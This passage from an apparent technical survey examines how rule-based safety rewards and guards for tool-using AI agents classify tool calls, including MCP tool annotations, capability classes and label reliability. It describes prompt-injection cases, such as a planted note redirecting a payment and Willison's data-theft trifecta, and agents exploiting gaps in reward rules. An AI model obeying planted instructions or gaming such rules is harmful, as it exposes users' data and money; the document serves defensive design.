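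For a rule-based reward, it is sensible to group two failures together if one rule would catch both. Li and colleagues gave their judge model a similar criterion, grouping failures that the same concrete fix would prevent. Grouping still requires judgement, because a broad rule catches more failures than a narrow one. It would be reasonable to choose the grouping before counting, and to also report the estimate under a coarser and a finer grouping.

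Even a good estimate doesn't account for how severe the failures are. Wiping a company's only backup and misnaming a file each count as one failure, so a low probability of seeing a new type of failure is a poor guide to how much damage it might do.

### Leaving one tool out

Samples of past failures can't include misuse of a tool that doesn't exist yet, but designers can simulate a new tool by hiding one they already have.

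They start with rollouts in which the harmful calls already have labels. They remove one tool, say `move_file`, from the tool list and set aside every rollout that uses it. Someone who has seen neither the tool nor those rollouts writes the rules. The designers then run the finished rules on the hidden rollouts and compute

$$G_j = \frac{u_j}{h_j}$$

where $h_j$ is the number of harmful calls to the hidden tool $j$, and $u_j$ is the number of those that match no rule. If the hidden rollouts contain 40 harmful calls to `move_file` and the rules catch 10, the miss rate is 75%. The designers repeat this for each tool, with fresh rules each time. Harmful sequences can count as a separate category, since they often involve both hidden and familiar tools.

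The test must also count false alarms, because a rule that penalises every call to an unfamiliar tool would have a miss rate of zero but would punish all the harmless calls too. Designers don't need to run the test on rules that match exact tool names, since those rules will miss every harmful call to the hidden tool. The test is informative for rules that use broader conditions.

Hiding a tool from whoever writes the rules is difficult. A person who helped build `move_file` can't forget it, and a language model that writes the rules will have read about many similar tools. Rules written with `delete_folder` in view will also probably handle `delete_file`, but that is weak evidence that they would handle a payment tool. A stricter test would hide a whole family of tools at once.

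Labels should preferably be based on what happened in the sandbox rather than on a model's judgement, which can depend on a tool's name. Demirkiran and Ernstberger replaced tool names with meaningless codes in 64 recorded steps and left the descriptions and arguments unchanged. The share of calls that Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked as a guard rose by 11.5 percentage points. It already blocked every unsafe call, so the additional blocks were all false alarms. Renaming the tools hardly affected GPT-5.6 Luna.

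Nobody seems to have published a leave-one-tool-out test of a rule-based safety reward. *ToolSafe* (2026) is similar in that it tested a trained guard on benchmarks whose tool descriptions differed substantially from those in the guard's training data. But a trained guard can generalise in ways written rules can't, and the study changed all the tools at once.

The closest published result is another experiment by Demirkiran and Ernstberger. They built a lookup table from 1,220 labelled agent steps in four domains. For each exact tool name, the table stored whether most of its calls were safe or unsafe. It labelled any unfamiliar name "safe", the most common label overall. With all four domains mixed, the table achieved an F1 score of 0.901. When the researchers held out one domain at a time, the score fell to 0.495, and the table missed all 209 unsafe steps that used unfamiliar tool names.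 With "unsafe" as the default, it would have caught all 209 but raised about 800 false alarms.

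## Can a rule be keyed to what a tool does instead of its name?

The lookup table failed on unfamiliar tools because its entries were tool names. A rule can refer to the effect of a call instead, such as destroying data or sending it to someone. For that, a labelling function has to sort each call into capability classes, which are categories of what a call can do:

$$\ell(u, x, s) \subseteq K$$

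- $u$ is the name of the tool, and $x$ stands for the arguments of the call.
- $s$ is the state of the environment just before the call, for example which files exist.
- $K$ is a fixed set of classes. For the file assistant, it could contain read, write, destroy, spend and send.

The result is a set because one call can belong to several classes. The assistant's old rule matched if the tool's name was `delete_file` and the user hadn't confirmed. The new version is

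$$m(a_t, c_t) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \text{destroy} \in \ell(u_t, x_t, s_t) \ \text{ and the user has not confirmed}$$

The table compares the two versions on the file assistant's five original rollouts, with a penalty of 2 for each matching call.

| What the agent does | Reward with the name rule | Reward with the class rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the three drafts without asking | −5 | −5 |
| Asks, gets a yes, deletes them | 1 | 1 |
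| Moves all three to the same file name | 1 | −3 |
| Calls `purge_archive` | 1 | −1 |
| Reads the payroll file and emails it with the summary | 1 | 1 |

The penalty applies to `purge_archive` as soon as the tool is labeled "destroy", without any edit to the rule. In the third row, the first move goes to an unused name and destroys nothing, but the second and third each replace a draft. The function can label these moves differently only because it uses the arguments and the state. The purge gets a smaller penalty than three separate deletions because it is a single call, so a designer might prefer to penalize each file destroyed. The rule still doesn't penalize the payroll leak, since neither reading nor sending counts as destroying.

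If `purge_archive` is added after training, a guard can still use its label, but it is too late to use it in the reward. The published evidence on class-based rules comes from guards, audits of tools and some supervised training, so it applies only indirectly to rewards.

### The four effects

*Small agents should know what their tools do* gives a concrete scheme. Its test environment, EffectWorld, simulates an office assistant and an online shop. Each tool declares one of four effects.

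| Effect | Meaning | Example | Rule of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Computes a result from its arguments alone | Turn "next Friday" into a date | Don't call it for a value you already have |
| Read | Looks at the state without changing it | List emails | Don't repeat it unless a write came in between |
| Write | Makes a change that someone can correct later | Move a calendar event | First read the state it will change |
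| Destructive | Makes a change that nobody can take back | Delete an event, send an email, pay for an order | Propose it and wait for the user's confirmation |

The rules for pure and read calls prevent wasted effort, and the rules for write and destructive calls are about safety. Whether a call counts as write or destructive depends on its consequences. Sending an email only adds a message to a mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipients will have read it. The destructive class therefore covers the file assistant's destroy, spend and send classes.

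Each tool also declares whether it is idempotent, meaning that calling it twice with the same arguments leaves the same state as calling it once. Cancelling an order is idempotent, but sending an email isn't, so an agent that retries after a timeout may send the email twice. Idempotence is separate from the tool's effect, and a separate rule can use it to forbid repeating writes that aren't idempotent.

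Finally, each tool has a list of the resources it reads and writes, given as patterns filled in from its arguments. For example, `update_event` reads and writes only the event whose identifier it receives, while `find_events` reads all events. If the list for the file assistant's `move_file` included the target path as a write, the rule for writes would require the agent to look at that path first. The same rule would have penalised the moves in the Gemini CLI incident unless the assistant had first looked at the destination.

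A program can check all this by replaying the recorded calls against the declarations, without a judge model. This check found 94 unconfirmed destructive calls by an untrained Qwen3-4B in 498 tasks. A reward could use the same count, although the researchers used their declarations for supervised training.

The idea comes from type-and-effect systems for programming languages, which Lucassen and Gifford described in 1988. These systems label each expression with the regions of memory it reads and writes, so a compiler can tell which computations have no side effects and which it can safely reorder. EffectWorld applies this idea to tool calls, treating two calls as conflicting if one writes to something the other uses. A compiler can work out effects from the program itself, but a rule for tool calls depends on someone declaring each tool's effects correctly.

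### Other ways to choose the classes

The four effects start from what tools do. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, started from what people could lose. They adapted System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from aviation and other high-risk engineering that looks for hazards in the interaction of parts that each work properly. Their example is a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. A user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting, and the agent moves the meeting but mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues. The analysis goes as follows:

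1. List the people affected, here the user and the other attendees.
2. List what each of them values. The user values privacy, and the attendees want to hear about changes promptly.
3. Turn each value into a loss, such as a leak of private information.
4. Find behaviour that could cause the loss, such as putting private details in an email.
5. Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, write requirements for them, and turn those into conditions that a program can check.

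The conditions need labels, and Doshi and colleagues proposed that tool servers supply at least three: what a tool can do, whether the data is confidential, and how far to trust the tool's output. A label can be "unsure", which could trigger a question to the user. The conditions forbid, require or allow a flow of data or sequence of calls, or make it depend on the user's confirmation. Requirements go beyond the four effects. For example, a condition might require the agent to email each attendee after every change to an event. A rule that only inspects the calls an agent makes can't penalise a missing email, so the reward would have to check for it at a later step.

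Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. The analyser quickly found leaks when the model lacked the conditions but none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. The result assumes that every label is correct, and the researchers left building a working enforcement system to future work.

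In *SafeToolBench* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model gives each tool scores instead of classes. It rates how sensitive the tool's required inputs are, what type of operation it performs, and how widely the damage could spread. The system stores the total for reuse, then adds scores for the user's instruction and how well it fits the call. A total is easy to compare with a threshold, but it doesn't show the kind of danger. A tool that permanently deletes one private note could get the same total as one that makes a reversible change to a company-wide setting, although only the deletion would need confirmation under the four effects.

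Even familiar category names cover different actions in different schemes. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) classifies both deleting a file and updating a configuration as "write", but sending a message as "execute". Under that scheme, a rule that required confirmation for every write would interrupt routine configuration updates and let the agent send messages without confirmation.

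### Who assigns the labels?

A label can come from the tool's developer, from a model that reads the tool's description, from an analysis of its source code, or from watching the tool run in a sandbox.

Developers know what their own tools do, but they often don't label whether a tool is destructive. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a census of 98,291 tools in which only 12.9% had a usable label for this.

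A model can label what a tool does from its description. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave a Claude model the names, descriptions and argument formats of 100 tools. The model agreed with human annotators on the main action of 90% of the tools, but on the full set of actions for only 69%. A missing label can leave a gap in a rule's coverage, and the missing label may be the dangerous one. For example, a tool that mainly writes reports might also email them. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so ordinary tools might be easier to label.

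Yan's annotators also saw only the descriptions, so these figures don't measure how accurate the descriptions were. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) found that 9.93% of tools had a description inconsistent with their code, and that 35% of servers had at least one such tool. In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), people rechecked a system's description-based risk labels for 97 tools against the source code and agreed with 69.8% of them on average, a smaller share than before they saw the code.

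Reading a tool's source code avoids misleading descriptions, but the results depend on how the code is analysed. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, searched code for risky keywords and patterns. They detected risky capabilities in both Python servers they tested but in none of the seven JavaScript ones, because their analyser couldn't handle JavaScript. Language models do better at reading code. In *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the models' labels matched human annotators' labels for 51 of 56 tools.

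Huang and colleagues ran the same nine servers in a sandbox, recorded file access, network connections and commands, and detected risky capabilities in all nine. Every server was vulnerable by design, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) compared descriptions with behaviour on a larger scale. A model checked the descriptions of 12,230 tools for three abilities: fetching outside text, reading private data and sending data out. It found 98.0% of the abilities that human reviewers recognised, and 85.5% of its labels were right. When a model used records of the tools in use instead, the figures were 98.8% and 95.1%. Only 1,062 of the 5,666 tools flagged from descriptions passed this second stage. A tool had to work in the researchers' setup to pass, so those that failed weren't necessarily mislabelled.

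In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) added the kinds of evidence one at a time. They tested eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones, which had hidden harmful code but kept the original descriptions. They then used a fixed set of logical rules to decide which tools to reject.

| Evidence available to the rules | Malicious tools rejected (of 8) | Harmless tools rejected (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
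| Description | 5 | 5 |
| + system calls while running | 5 | 0 |
| + effects observed with test inputs | 6 | 0 |
| + source code | 7 | 2 |

With descriptions alone, the rules did no better than chance. Adding test runs improved the results but couldn't reveal code that the test inputs never reached. Source analysis found some of that code, but it also led the rules to reject two legitimate tools with powerful abilities. There were only 16 tools, so each change in the results depends on a handful of decisions.

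These error rates don't measure the share of harm that a class-based reward would miss. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that agents in training exploit the most-used gaps first, so one wrong label on a tool the agent uses constantly could do more damage than ten on tools it rarely uses.

### Tools that fit every class

A shell tool runs whatever command the agent types, so it can read, overwrite, delete, pay and send. *Parasites in the Toolchain* found that a tool called `execute-command` had all three of the abilities it looked for. If the whole tool is given every label, a class-based rule would penalise an agent for listing a folder, so the labels have to be assigned to each call.

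*CARE* (2026), a guard for shell commands, does this with a dictionary of about 250 command names, sorted into nine risk classes with weights from 0 for reading to 1 for destruction. The guard also checks the arguments of some commands, such as `find`, which normally searches for files but can also start another program. It doesn't do this for `mv`, which moves files and has the same low weight of 0.15 as `mkdir`, which creates a folder. This layer of the guard would therefore treat a move that overwrites a file as a minor change, so the labelling function has the same gap as the earlier file assistant.

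More careful parsing helps up to a point. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a version-control command such as `status` counts as read-only if no option redirects it to another folder or configuration, the same command line doesn't change directory, and the folder doesn't contain certain files that could make the command run another program. The harness is meant to run a command without asking only if it parses every character exactly as the shell would, but it doesn't yet meet this standard. For example, it can't parse code passed to an interpreter or a command whose name is stored in a variable.

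Databases have the same problem, because a query that begins with `SELECT` normally only reads data but can call a function that changes something. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) therefore start each tool in the class of its broadest effect. They lower the class only if a call fits a narrow form known to be milder, not just because it lacks an alarming keyword.

A training reward can label a call after the sandbox has run it. A program can compare the files before and after each call, and label the call "destroy" if some content no longer exists anywhere. This would catch a move that overwrites a file, a purge and a deletion hidden in a script, whatever the command looked like. It would miss a document moved to a temporary folder that another program clears at night, since the loss comes later. A guard can't use this method on live files, because it has to decide before the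 call runs.

### When the same call can be right or wrong

Two calls can have the same tool, class and amount even if the user wanted only one of them. In an example from *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), Alice asks her agent to refund Bob 1,500 dollars. While checking her transactions, the agent finds a note in which an attacker, Eve, poses as Alice and instructs it to send the money to Eve. Both transfers would be `send_money` calls for 1,500 dollars. A rule about spending would treat them alike, and a list of approved recipients would need an entry for everyone Alice might pay.

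Ma and colleagues labelled the relationship between the call and the request. For every call, a language model answers five questions with values from fixed lists:

- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the goal clear?
- Does the action risk irreversible harm or the disclosure of private data?
- Does the tool serve the user's goal?
- Does the request justify the arguments?

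Fixed rules then allow or deny the call. The transfer to Eve fails the last question because Alice never named Eve. The model answers the first two questions from the user's request alone, so a planted note can't influence those answers.

The researchers tested this as a guard, with two open-weight models and 7,545 attack cases built from five standard templates. No malicious call got through, while the other defences they tested let through up to 3.14% of attacks. A reward could use the same labels, and its labelling function would then take the whole context $c_t$ as input, not just the state of the environment. The question about arguments would have caught the agent that removed three virtual machines other than the ones the user had named. But a model now has to judge every call, and an agent in training may learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

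### How fine should the classes be?

If the file assistant had only the classes "read" and "change", a rule against unconfirmed changes would penalise every saved edit. Checking for lost content doesn't fully solve this, since an ordinary edit also erases the previous version. The designers could narrow the class to changes to files that someone else wrote, then to those without a backup, and then to those that no program can regenerate. But ten such yes-or-no distinctions would give 1,024 possible combinations, so the designers would again have to make a long list.

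Yan's user study shows the trouble with coarse categories. Participants supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, and one group first set a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, rather than always allowing or never allowing the whole category. Three of the four categories contained both actions the task required and actions that went beyond it, so a blanket rule would have been wrong for some of them. Another five actions fell outside all four categories and ran automatically.

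Finer classes can be harder to apply consistently. Waghmare and Sufi grade actions on five levels by how fully someone can undo them. To count as exactly reversible, an action must leave a complete record of the earlier state, the user must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. One of the two authors approved ratings for 148 tools with help from an AI model, and only 75 matched the project's draft labels. By contrast, Yan's three annotators reached an agreement of 0.88 on broad types of action, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two studies asked different questions and used different procedures, so the comparison is only weak evidence that finer scales are less reliable.

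Finer labels may also expose a false assumption. In a draft, Waghmare and Sufi rated a commit in the version-control system Git as fully reversible. In a test, the documented undo command did not restore everything when a merge was pending, so the correct label depended on the repository's state.

It is sensible to split a class only if the two parts need different rules. Overwriting a file and emptying a folder can share the label "destroy" if both need confirmation, but saving an edit with a version history should have a different one. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a runtime guard, comes close to this in one test suite, where an eight-rule template covers all the applications, partly because several rules refer to effects. For example, every effect needs a matching permission, and a sensitive effect needs a single-use confirmation from the last ten minutes. In another suite, the policy for a shop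 with 16 tools needed 17 rules. The shared template still relies on a reviewed contract for each tool to interpret its effects, so some of the detail has moved from the rules into the labels.

### Dangers that lie in combinations

A rule has to cover a sequence of calls to catch the payroll leak. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a study in which the share of tools that act on the outside world rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. That leaves more tools that could complete such a sequence.

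Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent can access private data, it reads content an attacker could have written, and it can send data out. Language models can't reliably distinguish a user's instructions from instructions planted in a web page or an email, so planted text can make the agent collect the data and send it out. Willison's example, a GitHub MCP server, met all three conditions. It could read public issues that anyone can file, open private repositories, and publish their contents in a pull request.

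To write this as a rule, the designer adds two classes: "private" for calls that return private data and "untrusted" for calls that return text an outsider could have written. The program also keeps a running set of all labels in the session:

$$\Lambda_t = \bigcup_{j=1}^{t} \ell(u_j, x_j, s_j)$$

The rule then matches a call if

$$\text{send} \in \ell(u_t, x_t, s_t) \ \text{ and } \ \{\text{private}, \text{untrusted}\} \subseteq \Lambda_t$$

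The running set includes the current call because a single shell command could meet all three conditions. With ten tools in each class, a rule based on names would have to cover 1,000 combinations, while a rule based on what tools do stays the same length. Willison argues that users should avoid combining the three conditions at all, because catching 95% of attacks isn't good enough in security. A training penalty only makes that combination less likely, so by that standard a guard should also enforce the rule.

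The rule still misses the payroll leak, because the file assistant read no untrusted text and attached the wrong file by mistake. A stricter rule could drop the "untrusted" condition and penalise sending anything to an outsider after reading private data. It would catch the leak, but it would also penalise sending a harmless summary later in the same session. In a long session, it would eventually penalise nearly every outgoing message.

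Doshi and colleagues' confidentiality labels would be more precise because they attach to the data. Anything derived from a private event is at least as private as the event, and only an email that contains such data breaks the rule. But a model reads all its tool results together, and any of them may influence what it writes next, so a program can't easily tell which parts of an email came from the payroll file, especially if the agent has reworded them.

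Waghmare and Sufi tested a broad session rule by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Once the agent had read any data, their guard required approval for every call that could send data out, unless the destination was on an approved list. An attack had succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the responsible action in 29 of them. The guard would have required approval for all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that only separated reads from writes. The other 11 were visits to web pages, which the guard treated as a possible way to send data out because a web address can carry information.

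Across 1,209 harmless runs, the session rule would have required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule. Both would have interrupted the user about 1.6 times per run. An agent trained with penalties under the same conditions would have to ask for approval about that often on harmless tasks to avoid losing reward.

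## How far can a rule rely on the labels that MCP tools carry?

A class-based rule needs a label for every tool. Since March 2025, MCP servers have been able to attach optional labels, called annotations, to their tools. One annotation is a display title, and the other four are true-or-false hints about risk. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a post on the protocol's blog, gives an example of how a host application can use each hint.

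| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | What a host can do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something, not only add to what is there | true | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | false | Retry after a failure |
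| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or content, such as the web | true | Check the output for untrusted text |

If a server leaves out a hint, the host should assume the default value. All four defaults are the worst case, so a tool without annotations counts as one that may change things, destroy things, do further damage when called again and reach the outside world.

`destructiveHint` is meaningful only if the tool isn't read-only, because a read-only tool can't destroy anything. If a server marks its search tool as read-only, also marking it as non-destructive adds no information.

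The evidence on these hints comes from counts of published tools and from documents by the protocol's maintainers and two companies that run tool directories. None of it tests a training reward that uses the hints.

### From hints to capability classes

Let $r$, $d$ and $o$ be the values of `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` after the defaults have filled any blanks, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The labelling function can then start from

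$$\ell(u) = \begin{cases} \{\text{read}\} & \text{if } r = 1 \\ \{\text{write}\} & \text{if } r = 0 \text{ and } d = 0 \\ \{\text{write}, \text{destroy}\} & \text{if } r = 0 \text{ and } d = 1 \end{cases}$$

and add both "send" and "untrusted" if $o = 1$. It has to add both because `openWorldHint` covers traffic in either direction. A web search brings in text that a stranger may have written, while an email tool sends data out, and the hint is true for both. A designer could leave out "send" for read-only tools, but would then miss data that leaves inside a web address.

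MCP has no hint for "spend" or "private". The rule against combining Willison's three conditions needs a "private" label, so it can't rely on the hints alone. Hungerford and colleagues suggest that a host could at least detect when a session mixes closed-world tools that access data with open-world tools that communicate.

The function depends only on the tool $u$, not on the arguments or the state of the environment. A hint is fixed in the tool's definition, so a harmless `move_file` call gets the same hint as one that overwrites a document.

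The next table applies a penalty of 2, under the rule against unconfirmed destruction, to an agent that finishes its task with one unconfirmed call. In the third row, the task is only to list the files in the archive.

| Tool called | Hints from the server | Classes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `purge_archive` | Not read-only, destructive, idempotent, closed-world | write, destroy | −1 |
| `purge_archive` | None | write, destroy, send, untrusted | −1 |
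| `list_archive` | None | write, destroy, send, untrusted | −1 |
| `purge_archive` | Read-only, closed-world | read | 1 |

With full and accurate hints, the rule works on a tool that its designers had never seen. Without hints, the rule falls back on defaults, which still catch the purge but also lead it to penalize the agent for listing files. If the designers instead treated a missing hint as a sign of safety, the agent could list files without penalty, but the unannotated purge would become a coverage gap.

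The wrong annotation in the last row also creates a gap. A server's author could make this mistake by accident, by copying a block of hints from one tool to another and forgetting to edit it. Setting both `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint` to true has the same result under the formula, because the first hint makes the second irrelevant. A more careful function would label a tool with contradictory hints "destroy" until somebody had checked it.

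The defaults already assume the worst, so a server can change them only to label a tool as safer. A hint is therefore useful to a rule only when it makes the rule more lenient, which is also when a false hint does the most harm.

### Who can vouch for a hint?

The protocol's developers argued about this before they adopted annotations. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, agreed during the review that the information would be very useful if a client (the part of a host that talks to a server) could trust it. But he wondered what a client could do with a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer thought clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the title.

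Under the compromise they reached, every annotation is a hint, and each client decides how much weight to give it. Clients must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and the Model Context Protocol specification of July 2026 keeps that requirement. The documentation of the protocol's Java library, Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, is stricter and says clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

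The compromise doesn't settle which servers to trust. A company that runs its own servers behind a login has good reason to rely on their hints, but someone who installs a stranger's server has very little. According to the Model Context Protocol blog post, most clients don't make this distinction and treat a server as trusted once the user installs it.

According to the post, annotations are useful for deciding which calls need a confirmation prompt, helping users understand a tool, and informing a policy engine that also checks other signals. Such an engine might block open-world tools in any session that has accessed private data. But annotations don't make a model resist instructions planted in a calendar event, and a server can mark a tool read-only even if it deletes files. Annotations also don't describe combinations of tools. Hungerford and colleagues therefore advise developers to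 rely on sandboxes and network controls for guarantees.

They also propose asking whether each new annotation is a hint or a contract. They argue that an annotation that is only useful when true is really a contract, and that the system that authorises or runs the calls should enforce it. By that standard, a reward that penalises destructive actions taken without confirmation needs a contract, since one false `readOnlyHint` removes the penalty.

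### Three meanings of "destructive"

A rule that relies on the "destructive" hint can go wrong even when the server's author set the hint honestly, because the author and the rule's designer may understand "destructive" differently. MCP contrasts destructive changes with additive ones. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, which apply to servers in its public plugin directory, tell developers to set the hint to true if a tool can have irreversible outcomes, even if only in some modes or through side effects. In the review checklist for its own directory, Anthropic asks for the hint on tools that modify or delete data. Under a literal reading of these definitions, ordinary tools would get different labels.

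| Tool | MCP | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently deletes a file | true | true | true |
| Sends an email | false, since it only adds a message | true, since nobody can unsend it | unclear |
| Marks a task as done | true, since it changes an existing entry | false, since the user can change it back | true |

EffectWorld's four effects classify the email the same way OpenAI does. Under a rule that relies on `destructiveHint` as labeled, an agent would need confirmation to send email with one server's tool but not with an identical tool from another server. To apply the rule consistently, designers have to choose one definition of "destructive" and relabel the tools that don't follow it.

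### How many tools carry the hints?

Two counts from the summer of 2026 gave very different answers. Trofimov and Novikov, in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July, when it listed 18,688 distinct servers. They left out 9,454 servers that had no remote address, because reading their tool lists would have meant running the servers' code. They asked each of the other 9,234 for its tool list. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, and nearly all the rest failed to connect. They recorded the hints of 98,291 tools, keeping an explicit "false" separate from a missing value. They didn't call any tools, so they didn't test whether the hints were true.

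| Share of tools | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| `destructiveHint` set on a read-only tool | 52.8% | 26.0% |
| `destructiveHint` set where it applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Although 65.8% of tools set `destructiveHint`, most of them are also marked read-only, so the hint adds nothing. Among the tools where the hint can make a difference, about a quarter are marked destructive.

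One publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools and set all four hints on every one. The most common combination was read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world. It appeared on 39.9% of all tools, but on only 7.3% when that publisher was excluded. Much of the hint coverage therefore comes from one template, so a filled-in hint is weak evidence that someone thought about the tool.

A rule that follows the cautious defaults has to treat the 26.0% of tools with no hints as destructive, along with the 3.1% that are declared destructive. Together they make up at least 29% of all tools, and only about one in nine of them has an explicit warning. Excluding the largest publisher's tools, the share rises to at least half. Some of the unannotated tools surely are destructive, but we can't tell how many from the census.

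In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) studied servers that people install on their own computers. He drew 400 at random from the 7,258 active servers that a registry census on 22 August showed were published through npm, a package service for JavaScript. He tried to start each one once, without repairing anything or supplying credentials. Of the 400, 195 started properly, 150 failed, 53 needed credentials, and 2 were no longer available.

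The working servers offered 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no hints. Each of the 194 servers with at least one tool annotated either all of its tools (72 servers) or none (122). Afsar had earlier applied the same method to a hand-picked set of 24 reference and popular servers. Sixteen of those ran, and 41.5% of their tools had no hints. He attributes the lower share to the reference servers, which generally annotate their tools.

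### Why the two counts differ

Removing the largest publisher raises the 26.0% figure to 47.2%, which closes much of the gap with 58.8% and leaves a difference of about 12 percentage points. The two studies looked at separate parts of the registry, one at hosted servers and the other at local ones, and developers of hosted services may annotate more.

Chance could also explain much of it. Because servers annotate either all of their tools or none, Afsar's 2,766 tools amount to only 194 independent decisions. The largest server in his sample, with 300 tools, could alone move the result by almost 11 points. Counting servers instead of tools gives 63% without hints, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

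Both counts leave out servers that didn't respond, and neither weights tools by how often agents use them. If agents mostly use a few popular servers, the hand-picked set may better reflect the tools they encounter, even though it represents the whole registry poorly.

### What the hints can't express

Even complete and accurate hints leave out much of what a safety rule might need. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that books a trip on a budget of 1,500 euros. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at once. Both calls succeed, but the total exceeds the budget. The agent cancels the hotel and finds that the flight is non-refundable.

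To avoid this, the agent could have asked for a binding quote, placed a temporary hold, or checked whether it could cancel the flight. A host can't learn from the hints whether a tool offers any of these options. The server's author could honestly set `destructiveHint` to false for `book_flight`, because the call adds a booking and removes nothing, so a rule about destructive actions would allow the purchase.

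The booking is an example of one of the eight kinds of failure in their catalogue. For each kind, they worked out what a tool would have to provide to rule it out, then checked whether the hints could express that. They found that the hints help only with duplicated actions, and only to a limited extent. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and the connection drops before the agent gets a response. If `idempotentHint` is true, the agent can safely try again. If it is false, the hints provide no key that would let the server recognise the second attempt as the same payment, and no way to check whether the first payment went through.

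Some of the missing properties don't belong to a single tool. When two agents publish changes to the same document, the result may depend on who publishes last. Whether the order matters depends on both changes and on the document, so it can't be determined from a label on the publishing tool.

A tool's author can still explain such things in its description or build them into its arguments. But the way this is done will vary from tool to tool, so designers would have to write a separate rule for each, which is the problem capability classes were supposed to solve.

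### Proposals for new annotations

In March 2026, Hungerford and colleagues counted five open proposals for new annotations or closely related features. None has entered the protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists how the July 2026 specification differs from the previous one, and it includes no change to the four hints. The protocol's index of accepted and final proposals, whose newest entry dates from October 2026, doesn't include any of the five.

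SEP-1913 is the proposal that could help a class-based rule most. Staff at GitHub and OpenAI wrote it after running into gaps in their own use of MCP. According to a summary in Morrow's pull request *SEP-1862*, it would mark the results of a call, including marks for private data and suspected malicious activity. The marks could apply to single items, such as one email among many search results, and would stay with the data as it moved through a session. This would give the rule against data theft the "private" label it lacks. The marks would still come from the server, so a host would have the same reasons to doubt them.

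SEP-1862 proposes a check before a tool runs. If annotations could depend on the particular call, a server could mark a `move_file` call as destructive only when the target name already exists. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, still listed both proposals as drafts.

The charter set up an Interest Group to consider the proposals together, with Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI as facilitators. The group can only make recommendations. Its open questions include whether annotations should change between calls and whether a few well-defined hints are better than a larger vocabulary. It also has a repository for experiments, Model Context Protocol's *experimental-ext-tool-annotations* (2026). The latest addition was on 10 June, according to an index from that month.

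The maintainers have deliberately kept the vocabulary small. One of them, Jonathan Hefner, reviewed an early draft of another proposal and couldn't see how the new annotations would change a client's behavior. The same test is useful for a reward, where a new label is worth having only if it changes how some rule applies.

### Correcting labels before training

Most of the trust problem disappears in training, because the developer chooses the servers. The developer can copy the servers' hints into a separate table, replace any that prove wrong, and have the reward use the table instead of reading the hints directly.

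Hints that lower a tool's apparent risk are worth checking first, because an agent can learn to use a destructive tool without asking if the tool is marked read-only. Marking a harmless tool as destructive only teaches the agent to ask needless questions. Comparing the sandbox's state before and after a tool runs can reveal that it was wrongly marked read-only, and checking a few hundred tools this way is manageable.

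The developer can also add labels that MCP lacks by using `_meta`, a field in tool definitions for custom information. This works when one organisation controls both the server and the client. A training environment could already store "private" and "spend" there. An ordinary host application would ignore these labels, so they would help the reward but not a guard in someone else's product.

Servers used in training are probably more fully annotated than those an agent will meet in use. Developers tend to pick well-known servers that work, and in Afsar's comparison these have more annotations. An agent that sees the hints during training may then find them missing far more often in use, and training experiments would have to test whether it remains cautious.

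### What the tool directories check

After deployment, the agent encounters tools labeled by unknown third parties. A guard can still use these labels, and a host application can use them to decide when to ask for confirmation. However, *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) found that only 37.2% of 1,723 host applications had a step that blocks a tool call until someone approves it.

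Someone other than the server's author has to check the labels before a guard can rely on them. OpenAI and Anthropic partly do this for their directories, which list servers for use with their products.

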